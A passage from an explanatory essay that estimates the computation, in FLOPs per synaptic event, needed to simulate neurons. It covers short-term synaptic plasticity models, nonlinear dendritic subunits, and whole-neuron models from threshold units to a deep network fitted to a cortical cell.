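A fixed jump also leaves out the synapse's recent history. According to the documentation for CARLsim, a brain simulator, a spike uses up some of the neurotransmitter in the terminal, which weakens the response to the next spike. This effect is called short-term depression. Each spike also lets in calcium, which makes release more likely if another spike follows soon, an effect called short-term facilitation. Both typically act over about 100 milliseconds, much faster than the lasting changes involved in learning.

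*Dynamic Synapses in the Cortex* (Zador and Dobrunz, 1997) reviews an experiment that measured how large these changes can be. The experimenters stimulated a slice of rat visual cortex at irregular intervals for two seconds, averaging 4 pulses a second, and recorded the combined response of many synapses. The largest responses were more than five times the smallest. When they repeated the same sequence, they got nearly the same responses, so random release could not explain the differences. The variation was larger than the increase that long-term potentiation typically produces.

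The usual model of these effects comes from Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram. It uses two variables. The first, *x*, is the fraction of the synapse's neurotransmitter supply that is ready for release, and *u* is the fraction of that ready supply that a spike would use. Brian's *Short-term plasticity*, from the documentation of another simulator, gives these equations for the time between spikes:

d*x*/d*t* = (1 − *x*)/τ_d

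d*u*/d*t* = (*U* − *u*)/τ_f

The supply refills towards 1 with time constant τ_d, and *u* returns to its resting value, *U*, with time constant τ_f. If *M* is the effect that releasing the whole supply would have, then each spike has this effect:

effect = *M* × *u* × *x*

The spike then changes both variables, with *x* updated first:

*x* → *x* × (1 − *u*)

*u* → *u* + *U* × (1 − *u*)

The table shows the effect of each of five spikes at two synapses, as a fraction of *M*. The depressing synapse has the NESTML defaults, a *U* of 0.5 and a refill time constant of 800 milliseconds. It has no facilitation, so *u* stays at 0.5. The facilitating synapse has illustrative values, a *U* of 0.1, a τ_d of 100 milliseconds and a τ_f of 500 milliseconds.

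| Time of spike (ms) | Depressing: *x* | Depressing: effect | Facilitating: *x* | Facilitating: *u* | Facilitating: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 40 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 60 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 560 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

At the depressing synapse, the first spike uses half the supply. Over the next 20 milliseconds, the synapse replaces only 2.5% of what is missing, so the second spike has about half the effect of the first. The fourth spike has less than a sixth of the effect of the first. At the facilitating synapse, the effect more than doubles over the same four spikes. The one-FLOP model would add the same number for every spike.

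### Counting the operations

Between spikes, the distance of each variable from its resting value shrinks by a factor of e^(−Δ*t*/τ), where Δ*t* is the time since the last spike. The program can therefore leave the synapse alone until a spike arrives and then catch up in one go. An efficient version needs these steps for each event:

| Step | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Find the time since the last spike and divide it by each time constant | 3 |
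| Shrink both distances from rest | 2 |
| Convert the distances back to *x* and *u* | 2 |
| Multiply *M*, *u* and *x* | 2 |
| Update both variables after the spike | 2 |
| Add the effect to the neuron's total | 1 |
| Total, not including two exponentials | 12 |

A computer computes an exponential using several simpler operations. Carlsmith quotes the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who allowed ten operations for each. At ten operations per exponential, an event takes 32 FLOPs. If the program rounds times to the nearest millisecond, it can look up the exponentials in a stored table, which also removes the two divisions and reduces the count to 10. The lookups take time and memory, but a FLOP count doesn't include them.

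Simpler and more complicated versions are possible. Zador and Dobrunz report that Tsodyks and Markram could explain most of the variation between cortical neurons of one type with a single form of depression, which takes 8 operations and one exponential, or 18 FLOPs. Another group, including Larry Abbott and Juan Varela, used up to three forms of depression and one of facilitation for synapses nearer the surface of the cortex. The full version takes about 25 operations and four exponentials, or 65 FLOPs.

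### What depression does for a circuit

These extra operations are worth counting only if they change what a circuit can do. Abbott, Varela and colleagues (1997) argued that they do in *Synaptic depression and cortical gain control*. A cortical neuron's inputs fire at rates from less than 1 Hz to more than 200 Hz. If every spike had the same effect, the fastest inputs would mask changes in the slow ones. The team measured depression at synapses in rat visual cortex, built those measurements into a model neuron, and found that equal percentage changes in the firing rates of fast and slow inputs produced equal responses.

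Zador and Dobrunz explain why. Above about 10 Hz, the average effect of each spike is inversely proportional to the firing rate, *F*, so it equals *A*/*F* for some constant *A*. Multiplying by *F* spikes a second gives a total effect of *A*, whatever the rate. If the rate suddenly rises by Δ*F*, the first few spikes still have the old effect, and the total briefly becomes

(*A*/*F*) × (*F* + Δ*F*) = *A* + *A* × Δ*F*/*F*

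At the depressing synapse from the table, spikes at a steady 10 Hz have a total effect of 1.05*M* per second. At 200 Hz, the total is only 1.24*M*, although there are twenty times as many spikes. When the rate jumps from 10 to 20 Hz or from 100 to 200 Hz, the response briefly doubles, then falls most of the way back. The size of this brief increase depends only on the percentage change in the rate.

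Depression also makes activity more effective when it is spread over many inputs. Without it, one neuron firing at 50 Hz would have the same total effect as ten neurons firing at 5 Hz. With the depressing synapse above, the ten slow neurons have about 7.5 times the effect of the fast one. A model with fixed weights could not reproduce this difference, however precisely it stored the weights.

The effect of depression also varies between connections. Tsodyks and Markram (1997), in *The neural code between neocortical pyramidal neurons depends on neurotransmitter release probability*, found a wide range of depression rates between pairs of neurons. They found that synapses with slow depression mainly signal how fast the sending neurons are firing, while those with fast depression mainly signal whether the sending neurons are firing together.

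These experiments may overstate the effect in a living brain. The high calcium levels typically used in slice experiments increase release, which depletes the supply faster. The average synapse also receives spikes infrequently. At a steady 1 Hz, the depressing synapse above recovers to 83% of its full supply between spikes, so a fixed weight would approximate it fairly well.

But neurons seldom fire at steady intervals. If a neuron fires at 50 Hz for 2% of the time and is otherwise silent, it averages 1 Hz, but all its events come in rapid bursts, when depression matters most. Zador and Dobrunz show a recording of a neuron in an alert monkey that fired at about 60 Hz for two seconds while the animal watched a moving pattern. The pattern was close to the one that excited the neuron most, so everyday activity may be slower. How much depression changes the average event depends on how many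 spikes come in bursts, which can't be determined from an average firing rate.

### From two FLOPs to seventy

A program may be able to share the work of tracking recent spikes among synapses, much as it shares the decay of the conductance. All the synapses on one axon receive the same spikes. If they also had the same *U* and time constants, the program could calculate *u* × *x* once each time the neuron fired. Each of the neuron's 1,000 synapses would then need only a multiplication by its own *M* and an addition. Even if the axon had twenty kinds of synapse, tracking all twenty would add only 0.6 FLOPs per event.

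Random release makes this sharing less exact. Maass and Zador (1998) combined facilitation, depletion and random release in a model with five parameters per synapse. When one synapse releases a vesicle and its neighbour on the same axon fails to, the first has fewer vesicles left for the next spike, so their states diverge. A program that reproduced this would have to track each synapse separately. If only the average response matters, the shared calculation may be good enough.

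The table below gives totals at the standard count. Every row except the first and Sarpeshkar's includes the upkeep of a shared second-order curve.

| How the program treats a synapse | FLOPs per event |
|---|---|
| Instant jump of fixed size | 1 |
| Fixed weight with a shared curve | 4 |
| Recent spikes tracked once per axon | 5 |
| Recent spikes tracked at each synapse, with stored exponentials | 13 |
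| Recent spikes tracked at each synapse, with calculated exponentials | 35 |
| Sarpeshkar's filter and multiplication, without learning | 41 |
| Three forms of depression and one of facilitation at each synapse | 68 |

These mechanisms therefore support estimates from about 2 FLOPs per event, for a busy neuron with fixed weights and a shared curve, to about 70. Marblestone's best guess was 10 to 100, but this also allowed for other things that might affect a synapse's response, such as the mix of chemicals around it. He thought thousands of FLOPs per event would be "very strange", because a synapse has room for only a limited number of mechanisms and each is noisy. In an appendix on the website of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Carlsmith guesses that short-term plasticity needs at least a few FLOPs per event.

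The lower half of the range seems more likely, because the highest figures mostly come from repeating calculations that synapses could share. Recordings from many synapses on the same axon, at natural calcium levels and with natural patterns of spikes, would show how many kinds of short-term behaviour a program has to track. Modellers could also start with a network that performs a useful task with separate dynamics at every synapse, then replace those dynamics with one set per axon, and finally with fixed weights. If the network performed just as well with fixed weights, about 4 FLOPs per event would be enough for that network, even though its synapses would no longer behave like real ones.

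## Nonlinear dendrites: what happens between synapse and cell body

A program can keep one running total for all of a neuron's synapses only if their effects add up. In real dendrites they often don't, because the effect of a spike depends on the voltage where it arrives, which depends in turn on which neighbouring synapses are active. Modellers represent this with dendritic subunits, stretches of dendrite that each sum their own inputs and pass on a nonlinear response, so that doubling the input doesn't simply double the output. These subunits might add almost nothing to the FLOPs per event or multiply them a thousandfold, depending on how many there are and how often a program has to update them.

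### Why inputs do not simply add

Excitatory synapses have less effect as the voltage rises towards 0 millivolts, which neuroscientists call saturation. Suppose a short stretch of dendrite rests at −70 millivolts and has a leak conductance *L* that pulls it back there. If synapses add a steady excitatory conductance *E*, the voltage settles above rest by

rise = 70 × *E* / (*E* + *L*)

When *E* is a quarter of *L*, the rise is 14 millivolts. Doubling *E* gives 23 millivolts instead of 28, and no amount of excitation can take the rise past 70.

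Many inhibitory channels pull the voltage towards a level close to rest. Opening them alone hardly changes the voltage, but it gives the excitatory current another way out of the cell, an effect called shunting. An inhibitory conductance *I* of this kind adds to the bottom of the fraction:

rise = 70 × *E* / (*E* + *L* + *I*)

If *I* equals *L*, the 14 millivolts become 8 and the 23 become 14, so shunting acts more like division than subtraction. It mainly affects excitation that arrives nearby or passes the inhibitory synapse on its way to the soma. A program still needs only one addition per event to keep the totals *E* and *I* up to date, plus about four operations each time it calculates the voltage.

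NMDA receptors have the opposite effect to saturation. At rest, magnesium ions block most of their channels, and a rise in voltage drives the ions out. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, use this formula for the unblocked share, *G*, at a voltage of *V* millivolts:

*G* = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.077*V*) / 3.57)

| Voltage (mV) | Unblocked share | Distance from 0 mV | Relative current |
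|---|---|---|---|
| −70 | 1.6% | 70 | 1.1 |
| −40 | 14% | 40 | 5.6 |
| −20 | 43% | 20 | 8.7 |

Raising the voltage from −70 to −40 millivolts makes the current five times larger, although the voltage driving it falls by almost half. An active synapse can therefore strengthen the effect of its neighbours. In simulations of human neurons, Li and colleagues found that synapses with only AMPA receptors, the fast excitatory kind, always had a combined effect smaller than the sum of their separate effects. When the synapses also had NMDA receptors, the combined effect was larger than the sum if spikes arrived at scattered times, but mostly smaller if they all arrived together.

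If enough NMDA channels open, the rise in voltage opens more of them and the dendrite produces a local spike. Dendrites also have sodium and calcium channels that can produce spikes. A local spike may fade before it reaches the soma, or arrive as a much larger signal than the sum of the individual synaptic inputs. In slices of rat cortex, the combined response to inputs close together on one thin branch follows an S-shaped curve, while inputs on different branches simply add.

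### A neuron as a two-layer network

That pattern suggests a model with two layers, one for the branches and one for the soma:

output = F( Σⱼ *a*ⱼ × s( Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ ) )

Here *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if a spike has just arrived at synapse *i* of subunit *j* and 0 otherwise, and *w*ᵢⱼ is that synapse's weight. The function s is the subunit's S-shaped response, *a*ⱼ is how strongly the subunit affects the soma, and F turns the soma's total input into a firing rate. If s left its input unchanged, the formula would describe a point neuron, a model without dendrites.

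Suppose a neuron has ten subunits, every weight and every *a*ⱼ is 1, and s(*u*) = 1 / (1 + e^((10 − *u*)/2)). If spikes reach 20 synapses on one subunit, the soma's total is 1.05. If they reach two synapses on each of the ten subunits, the total is 0.18. With 100 active synapses, spreading them evenly gives the larger total, because a single subunit saturates at 1 while ten subunits at 0.5 each add up to 5. A point neuron would respond identically to both arrangements in each case.

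Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, tested the formula on a detailed computer model of a CA1 neuron from the hippocampus. They activated dozens of synapses at high frequency, in many arrangements across the upper dendrites, and treated each of the several dozen long, thin end branches as a subunit. Carlsmith reports that two layers explained 94% of the variance in the model cell's response and one layer explained 82%, so adding the second layer removed two-thirds of the unexplained variance. But the test covered firing rates, not the timing of individual spikes, and the strong, rapid stimulation was likely to bring out whatever nonlinearity the dendrites had.

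*Challenging the point neuron dogma* describes a similar model for a type of inhibitory neuron, in which some dendrites amplify their combined input and others saturate. The number of subunits a cell needs is less clear. Stephen Baccus, a neuroscientist, told Carlsmith he recalled Bartlett Mel estimating that about five would be enough. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reviews simulations that suggest more. In them, a human neuron could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once and a rat neuron 14. These are the most the dendrites can support, however, and normal input might rarely trigger that many.

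### Exclusive-or in a human dendrite

Exclusive-or (XOR) gives an output when exactly one of two inputs is active. A simple point neuron can't compute it, because if each input alone reaches the firing threshold, the two together must exceed it. XOR has therefore long been a test of whether a device does more than add.

Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, recorded from dendrites in human cortex kept alive outside the body. They discovered a calcium spike that is largest when the input just reaches threshold and shrinks as the input grows. Li and colleagues give a formula for a model of this spike, in which the current that produces it is 36% of its full size when the dendrite's voltage is 12 millivolts above the threshold of −36 millivolts.

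Gidon and colleagues showed the XOR in a simulation, using a model neuron constrained by their recordings, with two groups of synapses on its upper dendrite. Activating either group alone triggered the calcium spike, but activating both made the input too strong and suppressed it. According to the review of human neuron models, the soma in the same work computed an ordinary OR. Nobody has yet recorded a living human neuron computing XOR from natural input.

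Fişek and Häusser's *Are Human Dendrites Different?* (2020) describes the Gidon study and one other as the first to make patch-clamp recordings from the dendrites of human cortical neurons, using a fine pipette sealed to the cell. Matthew Larkum, who worked on the Gidon study, said in a news item from ECN, a neuroscience centre in Berlin, that researchers still lacked information about how these dendrites behave when the whole brain is active. He also said that human dendrites might not be unusual, because almost nothing was known about such dendrites in other species.

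Li and colleagues tested the idea with more realistic input in three model human neurons. When spikes arrived at random times for most of a second, XOR worked in the dendrite and at the soma. It appeared in at least 18 of every 20 runs, whether the synapses sat together on one branch or were scattered over several. When both groups of synapses were active, they held the voltage so high that the cell could no longer produce distinct spikes. XOR failed when all the synapses fired at the same moment, because the voltage fell back too soon. The simulations contained no inhibitory synapses, which would probably make such a long, high plateau harder to reach in a real brain.

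Even if human neurons routinely compute XOR, doing so adds little to the FLOP count. If *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1 and *z* = *x* + *y*, then *z* − 2 × max(0, *z* − 1) gives their XOR in all four cases, using five operations including the first addition. The experiment is evidence that one neuron can do a job people usually assign to a small network, but that network needs very little computation.

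### Why branching limits the cost

Dario Amodei suggested a general reason to expect dendrites to add little computation. He argued that most dendritic computation applies nonlinear functions to sums of some of the neuron's inputs. Dendrites form a branching tree, so each input joins one subunit, and a neuron can't have more subunits than inputs.

In the example Carlsmith gives, a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes one FLOP and each nonlinear function takes 10. A point neuron adds all the inputs and applies one nonlinear function:

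1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOPs

With ten subunits of 100 inputs each, the program applies a nonlinear function in each subunit, adds the ten results at the soma and applies a final one there:

10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOPs

Each subunit adds 11 FLOPs, so the maximum of 1,000 subunits would add 11,000, about eleven times the point neuron's total. This upper bound also depends on how many FLOPs the nonlinear function takes. Ten is a generous estimate for the simplest function in common use, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Christiano thought this function needs less than one FLOP. If it took one, 1,000 subunits would only triple the point neuron's total.

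Branching limits the FLOP count because it stops the subunits from sharing inputs. In an ordinary artificial network, each of ten units in the first layer could receive all 1,000 inputs, which would take 10,120 FLOPs. With 1,000 units, the total would exceed a million.

Real dendrites may be less restricted. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that earlier models followed the shape of the tree and so gave each synapse a single pathway to the output. It presents evidence that one tree can contain parallel pathways. For example, the same input can act through fast and slow channels that respond differently to voltage. Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018), in *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*, had tried a version of this by sending every input to a subunit through two channels, with time constants of about 6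 and 26 milliseconds. This improved their predictions of a model cell's voltage more than increasing the number of subunits from one to 23 did. With ten subunits, using two channels for each would take 2,230 FLOPs, roughly twice as many as using one. Signals that spread from the soma back into the dendrites also complicate the argument, although the branches still limit how much one part of the tree can affect another.

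Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted found the tree argument plausible. Druckmann did not, and he was also unconvinced by the argument that small multi-layer networks can model dendrites with little computation. He doubted that the detailed models neuroscientists usually use capture everything a neuron does. Poirazi and colleagues' 94% measures how well a simple model matches a more complicated one, so if the complicated model is incomplete, the real cell could differ from both. The tree argument has the same weakness, because it limits the number of nonlinear functions but assumes each one is simple. A subunit whose response depends on its recent history could need far more than ten FLOPs.

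### Subunits that run on a clock

A larger problem with applying the tree argument to synaptic events is that the figures of 1,010 and 1,120 FLOPs are for one pass through all the inputs, and include an addition for every synapse. If additions are counted only when spikes arrive, the whole neuron needs only about one a millisecond at the standard count. But a subunit's voltage keeps changing between spikes, so a program may have to recalculate the subunit's response every millisecond even when no spike has arrived.

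In that case the program does one addition a millisecond for the event, 10 FLOPs for the soma's nonlinear function and 11 FLOPs for each subunit. The last column below is for a program that updates the soma every millisecond but the subunits only every 10 milliseconds.

| Subunits | FLOPs for one pass through all inputs | FLOPs per event, subunits updated every 1 ms | FLOPs per event, subunits updated every 10 ms |
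|---|---|---|---|
| None (point neuron) | 1,010 | 11 | 11 |
| 5 | 1,065 | 66 | 17 |
| 10 | 1,120 | 121 | 22 |
| 25 | 1,285 | 286 | 39 |
| 100 | 2,110 | 1,111 | 121 |
| 1,000 | 12,010 | 11,011 | 1,111 |

With updates every millisecond, a neuron with 100 subunits takes about 100 times as many FLOPs as a point neuron updated equally often, and one with 1,000 subunits takes about 1,000 times as many, so the elevenfold cap no longer applies. At 1e14 events per second, 100 subunits per neuron would bring the brain's total to about 1e17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range for synaptic transmission.

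These figures leave out the decay of the synaptic currents. Each subunit needs its own copy of the shared curve, which takes about 3 FLOPs per millisecond, so 100 subunits would add another 300 FLOPs per event. Busier neurons need fewer FLOPs per event, because nearly the same total per second is divided among more events. At the 2,800 events per second that Lennie's figures imply for a cortical neuron, 100 subunits take about 400 FLOPs per event instead of 1,111.

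A program might not need to update so often. NMDA currents last for tens of milliseconds, so recalculating their effect every 10 milliseconds could be accurate enough, but a sodium spike in a dendrite would be over before the next update. The program could instead update a subunit only when a spike reaches it. Each arriving spike would then require about 12 FLOPs, including the addition, however many subunits there are. This restores something like Amodei's cap, but the subunit's output must fade between spikes according to a simple rule, and a dendrite that can sustain its own voltage may not follow such a rule. Carlsmith thought it might be possible to avoid updating at every step, and noted that many artificial models of dendrites use fewer than 100 subunits.

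### What dendrites do in living animals

The amount of computation a simulation needs therefore depends heavily on how many subunits act separately. Experiments on brain slices can't determine this number, because nobody knows which patterns of input the dendrites would receive in a working brain. Recordings from living animals seem at first to conflict.

Moore, Ravassard and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamics of cortical dendritic membrane potential and spikes in freely behaving rats*, implanted bundles of four fine electrodes in the brains of nine rats. Occasionally, glial cells appeared to seal a piece of dendrite against the electrode tips, which let the team record its voltage without piercing it. They obtained 25 such recordings, some lasting days. They report in their summary that the dendrites produced five times as many spikes as the somas of pyramidal neurons during sleep and ten times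 as many while the rats explored. But their medians for running rats, 12.8 spikes a second in dendrites and 1.99 in somas, imply a factor of about six.

If dendrites spike that much more often than somas, most dendritic spikes must stay local, and a model with only one nonlinear function would miss them. The team suggested that dendritic spikes might account for most of the energy the brain uses, which would probably leave even less energy for ordinary spikes than Lennie calculated. But the somatic rates came from other neurons, so the comparison of firing rates is indirect. The team also had to infer from the shape of the signals that the signals came from dendrites, and relied partly on a computer model to argue that the spikes started there rather than spreading from the soma.

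Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, used a fluorescent voltage indicator to film both the soma and several upper dendrites of individual neurons in an area of mouse cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. In awake mice, spikes spread from the soma into the dendrites 77 times a minute. Brief events confined to one branch occurred only 3.25 times a minute, and the team never saw one set off a spike at the soma. Moore and colleagues found dendritic spikes in running rats at a rate equivalent to 768 a minute, more than 200 times the rate of these local events.

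Slower changes in voltage also tended to appear throughout the upper dendrites. For branches more than 300 micrometres apart, the correlation between these changes was 0.73 under anaesthesia and 0.50 in awake mice. Because of recording noise, even branches with identical voltages would have shown correlations of only about 0.94 and 0.85, respectively. Correcting for this noise raises the awake figure to roughly 0.6, so the branches' voltages still differed considerably.

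The team also used light to make single branches more active, which mostly affected only the targeted branch. They concluded that the branches usually behave alike mainly because they receive similar input, and less because voltage spreads freely between them. A different pattern of input might therefore make the branches behave differently from one another. The mice were anaesthetised or resting quietly for most of the recordings, and it isn't known whether the result holds during demanding tasks or in other types of neuron.

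*The dendritic engram* reports that studies tracking calcium instead of voltage mostly agree that the soma and dendrites are active together. In *Functional clustering of dendritic activity during decision-making*, Kerlin, Mohar and colleagues (2019) filmed calcium in mice making touch-based decisions. Most dendritic signals coincided with activity across the whole cell, but task-related signals differed between branches and formed clusters about 10 micrometres across within a branch.

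Wong-Campos and colleagues explain that calcium signals can differ between branches with nearly the same voltage because calcium channels respond so steeply to voltage that a small difference in voltage can produce a large difference in calcium. The calcium also stays close to where it entered, spreading about 2 micrometres in 100 milliseconds, while voltage spreads about 200 micrometres. Separate calcium signals may affect learning, which depends on calcium, without much affecting when the neuron fires.

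There is better evidence that NMDA spikes affect firing. *Can NMDA Spikes Dictate Computations of Local Networks and Behavior?* describes recordings from the visual cortex of awake and lightly anaesthetised animals in which images set off NMDA spikes in the upper dendrites. The spikes made the neurons more selective for lines at particular angles. Wong-Campos and colleagues found that a puff of air on the whiskers raised the voltage across the upper dendrites for about 400 milliseconds, possibly because of NMDA spikes. Such an event is nonlinear, but because it is so widespread, a program could represent it with one subunit.

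Of these recordings, the 2026 ones are the best evidence on how independently dendrites act, because the team recorded from the soma and dendrites of the same cell at the same time. They suggest that neurons of this type are unlikely to have 100 or more independent subunits in a quiet animal. They don't rule out a larger number in the rats Moore and colleagues studied, which were moving freely and may have been using more distant dendrites.

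### One nonlinear function for the whole tree

Ujfalussy and colleagues asked how much adding subunits would improve a model's accuracy. Nobody could record all of a neuron's inputs in a living animal, so they took a detailed model of a neuron from mouse visual cortex and adjusted its inputs until its dendrites behaved like real ones. The model had more than 600 excitatory and 200 inhibitory synapses, whose input rates rose and fell as they might when the animal saw moving stripes. They then removed the spikes from the voltage at the soma and tried to predict what remained with much simpler models.

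A single subunit that added all the inputs and applied one nonlinear function explained over 90% of the variance. Using 23 subunits raised this only to 91.5%. Over a wider range of inputs, extra layers of subunits improved the predictions by 2 percentage points at most. In a model of a granule cell, a small neuron from the cerebellum, simply adding the inputs explained 95%. Dendritic subunits improved the predictions more for a CA1 cell, and a model with five subunits in two layers predicted over 95% of its response.

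This seems to conflict with the 12-point improvement that Poirazi and colleagues found. The inputs probably explain much of the difference. Ujfalussy and colleagues showed that model neurons could respond very differently from one another to the short, regular bursts common in slice experiments, but almost identically to realistic input. Also, Poirazi and colleagues predicted firing rate, while Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted voltage below the firing threshold.

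When the team removed nonlinear channels from the detailed cell, the best-fitting excitatory effects in the single-subunit model became smaller and shorter. Much of what active dendrites did was change the size and duration of each synapse's effect, which a simple model can capture in its weights and time constants without extra operations. The neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith mentioned to Carlsmith a similar idea, that some active dendrites may make inputs add more evenly by boosting distant signals that would otherwise fade.

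At the standard count, with updates every millisecond, going from one nonlinear function to 23 subunits would raise the computation from 11 to 264 FLOPs per event. For the cortical cell, that is 24 times the computation for a gain of about 1.5 percentage points in accuracy. But a small error in voltage can matter a great deal when the neuron is close to firing, and the extra subunits did improve predictions of large rises in voltage, which are the most likely to cause spikes. *Analysis of dendritic input currents during place field dynamics* (Fogel and Ujfalussy, 2026) describes a way to trace the current reaching a model neuron's soma back to its sources, which could help show which dendritic events come before a spike.

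For cortical neurons like those in these studies, five to ten subunits seem reasonable. According to the table, that means about 17 to 120 FLOPs per event, depending mainly on how often the program updates the subunits. Large neurons deeper in the cortex may need more, since their long upper dendrites produce powerful calcium spikes. Deep networks trained to imitate a detailed model of one of these cells have needed far more computation than any of the subunit models here.

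## What it costs to model a whole neuron, per synaptic event

Synapses, currents and dendrites each add to the FLOPs per synaptic event. We can count them all together by taking a complete model of a neuron and dividing the FLOPs it uses per second by the number of synaptic events the neuron receives per second. At the standard count of 1,000 events per second, a model that runs at a million FLOP/s uses 1,000 FLOPs per event. This total includes computing whether the neuron fires.

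### Four models, eight orders of magnitude

| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOPs per event | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold unit, updated every 10 ms | 100 | 0.1 | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich's model | 13,000 | 13 | 1.3e15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, one compartment | 1.2 million | 1,200 | 1.2e17 |
| Deep network fitted to one cortical cell | 2e10 | 2e7 | 2e21 |

The first three rows count only the FLOPs used after the inputs are summed, so each needs one more FLOP per event for the additions. That matters only in the first row, where it raises the figure from 0.1 to 1.1.

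Most artificial networks consist of threshold units, each of which sums its inputs and passes on whatever exceeds a threshold. This takes about one FLOP. Such a unit can represent how fast a neuron fires but not when each spike occurs, and it keeps no state from one update to the next.

Izhikevich's model, one of those Carlsmith considers, does produce spikes. It has two variables, the voltage *v* and a slower recovery variable *u*, and with an input *I* it changes them every millisecond like this:

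*v* → *v* + 0.04*v*² + 5*v* + 140 − *u* + *I*

*u* → *u* + *a* × (*b* × *v* − *u*)

When *v* reaches 30 millivolts, the model records a spike, resets *v* and raises *u*. The first line takes eight operations, the second takes four, and checking for a spike takes one, for a total of 13. By changing a few constants, a modeller can make the neuron fire steadily, in bursts, or more and more slowly, as different cortical neurons do. But *u* doesn't correspond to any particular ion channel, and the model has no dendrites.

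Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 model calculates the sodium and potassium currents that cause a spike, so it can predict what happens if a drug blocks one of them. Three variables describe how far the channels' gates have opened. Each has an opening rate and a closing rate, and calculating either rate from the voltage takes an exponential. At ten FLOPs per exponential, the six rates account for 60 of the roughly 120 FLOPs in each 0.1-millisecond step. The version in the table treats the whole cell as one compartment with a single voltage, so it too leaves out the dendrites.

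### Seven layers to imitate one cell

The last row of the table comes from an attempt to include them. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) asked how large an artificial network must be to predict a neuron's output from its input.

The team's target was an existing computer model of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of rat cortex, not a living neuron. The model divides the cell into 639 compartments, each with its own voltage, and includes 12 kinds of ion channel. Each compartment had one excitatory synapse, with both AMPA and NMDA receptors, and one inhibitory synapse, for a total of 1,278 synapses. Spikes arrived at random, at rates that varied over periods of 10 milliseconds to a second. The team compared this input to 8,000 excitatory synapses at 1 Hz and 2,000 inhibitory ones at 4 Hz, which makes 16,000 events a second.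 The simulated cell fired about once a second.

As a trial, the researchers fitted a network to a much simpler target, an integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away and fires at a threshold. A single hidden unit was enough. For the layer 5 cell, they searched through many fully connected networks without finding a good fit. They succeeded with a temporal convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every moment in time. It had seven layers with 128 channels each.

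This network explained 94.6% of the variance in the soma's voltage. The team measured spike prediction with AUC, the chance that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The network scored 0.9911, but at the threshold the team chose, it still wrongly predicted a spike in 0.2% of the silent milliseconds. A cell that fires once a second has 999 silent milliseconds for each one with a spike, so that rate produces about two false alarms for each real spike. Some of those may have been real spikes predicted a millisecond or so early or late.

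They then removed the NMDA receptors, leaving only AMPA receptors at the excitatory synapses, and increased the input so that the cell still fired about once a second. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units now reached an AUC of 0.9913, compared with 0.9769 for a similar one-layer network on the full cell. The cell still had its other active channels and occasionally produced calcium spikes, so most of the need for depth came from the NMDA receptors. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), the version published in *Neuron*, gives the depth needed for the full cell as five to eight layers.

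### Where the 20 million comes from

By the count in Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues' *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), the seven-layer network has about 10 million parameters, nearly all of them weights. To move forward by a millisecond, the network uses each weight once, in one multiplication and one addition:

10 million weights × 2 FLOPs × 1,000 milliseconds = 2e10 FLOP/s

Dividing by the 16,000 events a second that the simulated cell received gives 1.25 million FLOPs per event. Dividing by 1,000 events a second instead would give 20 million.

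The calculation also counts multiplications by zero. At 16,000 events a second, only about 16 of the 1,278 input channels have a spike in any millisecond. The first layer takes input from all 1,278 channels, while each later layer takes input from only 128, so well over half of the weights must be in the first layer. A program that skipped the zeros would avoid nearly all of that layer's multiplications.

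The method of counting matters even more for the one-layer network that was sufficient without NMDA receptors. If that network used 43 milliseconds of input, like the one-layer network that failed on the full cell, it would have 1,278 × 128 × 43, or about 7 million, weights. If we count every weight every millisecond, it takes 1.4e10 FLOP/s, only slightly less than the seven-layer network. If we count weights only when a spike arrives, each event takes 128 × 43 = 5,504 additions, and the output takes a few hundred more FLOPs per millisecond. So removing the NMDA receptors made the network much shallower, but whether it also greatly reduced the computation depends on how we count.

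Beniaguev and colleagues found that their network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model it imitated. The difference probably has more to do with hardware than with FLOPs, since graphics chips are very good at running convolutional networks. If each of the detailed model's 639 compartments needed as many FLOPs as a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, the model would need 7.7e8 FLOP/s. Its extra channels and finer time steps might multiply that by about twenty, which would only match the network's FLOP/s.

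### The same cell with 5,329 parameters

The team also released its simulated data so that others could look for smaller networks. Spieler and colleagues found one, the Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron, by building in some of what neuroscientists know about neurons. A convolutional network has to store a separate weight for every moment in the recent past, whereas a real neuron's voltage and currents decay. The ELM neuron therefore has about 20 memory units, each a number that decays at its own rate. Every millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer of 40 units takes in the synaptic inputs and the current memories and computes how the memories should change. The model then predicts the voltage and the chance of a spike from the memories alone.

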